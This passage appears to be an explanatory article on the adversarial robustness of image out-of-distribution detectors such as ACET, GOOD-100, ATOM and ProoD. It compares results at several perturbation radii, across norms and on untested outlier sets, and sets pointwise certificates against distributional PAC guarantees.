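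Generated outliers can reveal failures that a developer can understand, while a pattern of pixel noise gives much less information about what to fix. For example, the Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images, and SSD, another detector that learns features without labels, repeatedly accepted faces of blond white women.

Yoon and colleagues also tested each detector on the worst cases they had found for the others. These transferred more easily between similar detectors, such as ACET and Outlier Exposure, while Outlier Exposure and CSI each rejected the other's worst cases. Running two dissimilar detectors together may therefore help, although an attacker who searched against both at once could find more effective images than these.

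### Larger radii

Robustness at one radius is also weak evidence of robustness at a larger one. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks again at a radius of 0.03, three times the radius used in training. The table compares ACET with GOOD-100.

| Outliers | ACET, attacked at 0.01 | ACET, attacked at 0.03 | GOOD-100, attacked at 0.01 | GOOD-100, attacked at 0.03 | GOOD-100, guaranteed at 0.03 |
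|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 34.5% | 54.7% | 47.9% | 46.5% |
| House numbers | 88.0% | 49.1% | 58.9% | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| Classrooms | 91.2% | 47.7% | 61.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

ACET beats GOOD-100 by at least 19 points on every set at the smaller radius but trails it on every set at the larger radius, 0.03. A stronger attack should not restore ACET's lead at 0.03 on CIFAR-100 and classrooms, because GOOD-100's guarantee is several points above ACET's result. On house numbers, the gap of 0.9 points is small enough to be sampling error. GOOD-100 is still a poor choice for most uses because it detects unaltered outliers so poorly.

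GOOD-100 may hold up better at the larger radius because the bound it trains on seems to grow only gradually as the ball expands. ATOM follows ACET's pattern. When Meinke and colleagues retrained it with CIFAR-100 as inliers and attacked it with CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC fell from 50.3% at a radius of 0.01 to 10.4% at 8/255.

The drop isn't always large. With house numbers as inliers and CIFAR-100 as outliers, doubling the radius to 0.06 lowered ACET's score only from 99.4% to 90.4%. A tester who doesn't know how far an attacker will go should therefore report results at several radii, including some above the training radius.

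### Other norms and common corruptions

An l-infinity guarantee covers very little when the attacker's limit is measured in a different norm. An attacker with an l2 limit of 0.55, enough to reach a corner of the l-infinity ball of radius 0.01, could instead raise a single pixel value from 0 to 0.55, a change 55 times that radius. The largest l2 ball that fits inside the l-infinity ball has a radius of only 0.01. Converting CCU's guarantee in the other direction, from l2 to l-infinity, was just as unhelpful.

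ProoD's way of combining a classifier with a discriminator would work for any norm if someone could bound the discriminator's output. Meinke and colleagues note that bounding it would require a method other than interval bound propagation.

Common corruptions, such as blur, fog and image compression, also tend to move images outside the ball. Halving the contrast of a picture with an average value of 0.5 moves a pixel from 0.9 to 0.7, a change 20 times as large as a radius of 0.01. The closest evidence here is the colour search, which lowered GOOD-80 from 94.3% to 66.4% and the Mahalanobis detector from 99.3% to 48.4% through changes that a different camera or lamp might partly produce. But the search picks the most damaging settings for each image, while fog and poor lighting aren't chosen to fool a detector, so the losses are poor estimates of what ordinary corruption would do. They also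 don't measure the effects of blur or compression.

### Outlier datasets nobody sampled

A detector can also fail on untested outliers, even ones that resemble those it rejected. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested their digit networks on notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in many typefaces, and on Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from many alphabets. The results at a radius of 0.3 were as follows.

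| Network | Measure | notMNIST | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-100 | Ordinary AUROC | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GOOD-100 | Adversarial AUROC | 99.9% | 50.7% |
| GOOD-100 | Guaranteed AUROC | 99.3% | 1.8% |
| CCU | Ordinary AUROC | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| CCU | Adversarial AUROC | 99.6% | 3.4% |

Testing GOOD-100 only on typefaces would give a proof of almost perfect performance on letters but no warning about handwriting. A loose proof may explain part of GOOD-100's gap, but not CCU's, which was measured using only attacks. Some of these characters, like some EMNIST letters, may also pass for digits.

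Robustness may not even extend to new images from the collection that supplied the training outliers. Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM with outliers from OpenImages and attacked it on other images from OpenImages. Its adversarial AUROC was 22.3% on those images but 98.8% on iSUN, a collection of scenes. They found the low result surprising, and it means that a tester can't assume a detector is robust to outliers just because it was trained on similar ones.

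A detector can also benefit from being tuned on the test outliers. The Mahalanobis detector in the study by Yoon and colleagues used 1,000 images of house numbers to weight its layers. Its AUROC on unaltered outliers was 99.3% for house numbers and 79.6% for faces. After the study's search inside the ball, these fell to 58.1% and 3.5%.

Generating outliers doesn't remove this gap, because people still choose the dataset that the generator transforms or imitates. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect result on their test would not guarantee that a detector rejects every outlier.

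### Inputs far from all data

The theorem by Hein and colleagues, mentioned at the start, concerns inputs that are far from everything in training. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear, apart from a constant, inside each. If we multiply an input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\beta$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form

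$$f_k(\beta x) = a_k \beta + c_k$$

If one class has the largest slope $a_k$, its lead over every other class grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. For two classes with slopes 0.2 and 0.1 and no constants, the confidence is 73% at $\beta = 10$ and 99.995% at $\beta = 100$. An energy score has the same weakness because it also grows without limit if any slope is positive. A Mahalanobis score usually changes in the opposite direction, because the features get farther from every training class.

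Meinke and colleagues built ProoD's discriminator so that its output must fall in most directions. Its last layer computes

$$g(x) = b - \sum_j e^{h_j} u_j(x)$$

where $u_j(x)$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer and $h_j$ are numbers learned in training. Each $u_j$ comes from a ReLU, so it is never negative, and each weight $-e^{h_j}$ is always negative. Far out along the direction of $x$, each $u_j$ changes at a constant rate as $\beta$ grows. That rate can't be negative, because $u_j$ would then eventually fall below zero. If at least one rate is positive, $g$ falls without limit, the discriminator's probability that the input is an inlier goes to 0, and the combined confidence goes to $1/K$.

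The theorem fails only in directions where the whole last hidden layer stops changing. Meinke and colleagues looked for such directions with gradient ascent on spheres of radius 100 and then 1,000. In all 100 directions the search produced, the discriminator's probability still fell towards 0.

They also followed CIFAR-100 images outwards along random directions. Most CIFAR-10 networks reached maximum confidence, even those that had low confidence on the original image. GOOD stayed unconfident because its last hidden units all switched off. That also made its gradients exactly zero, so the search for directions that raise confidence couldn't run on it. No theorem rules out such directions for GOOD.

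These results matter more for unscaled measurements than for images, whose pixel values are bounded. A broken sensor might give a value a thousand times too large, which is far outside a ball of radius 0.01 around an ordinary faulty reading. ProoD's theorem describes only a limit, though, so it doesn't bound the confidence for any particular input.

### Guarantees for one outlier and for a distribution

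Certificates such as those of GOOD and ProoD are pointwise, because each covers the ball around one given outlier.

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) offers a different type of guarantee, which limits how often a detector misses outliers from a whole distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". If $Q$ is the distribution of outliers, such a guarantee has the general form

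$$P_{z \sim Q}\big(s(z) \le \tau\big) \ge 1 - \eta$$

and holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random data used to establish it. Here $\eta$ is the permitted share of missed outliers and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the two kinds of guarantee aren't directly comparable, since one concerns whole distributions and the other individual inputs.

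A pointwise guarantee holds against any attacker who stays inside the ball, but it doesn't extend to new outliers. A distributional guarantee covers future outliers from $Q$, including ones that look nothing like the examples already seen. But it doesn't cover attacks, because an image altered to fool the detector no longer comes from $Q$.

A tester can draw outliers at random from $Q$ and try to certify the ball around each one. Suppose the threshold is fixed in advance and the proof succeeds for 980 of 1,000 outliers. The tester can then say, with 95% confidence, that the proof would fail for at most about 2.9% of outliers from $Q$. This limit applies to new outliers from $Q$, even if an attacker perturbs them within the ball. It gives no assurance about other distributions, such as handwritten letters when $Q$ consists of typeset ones.
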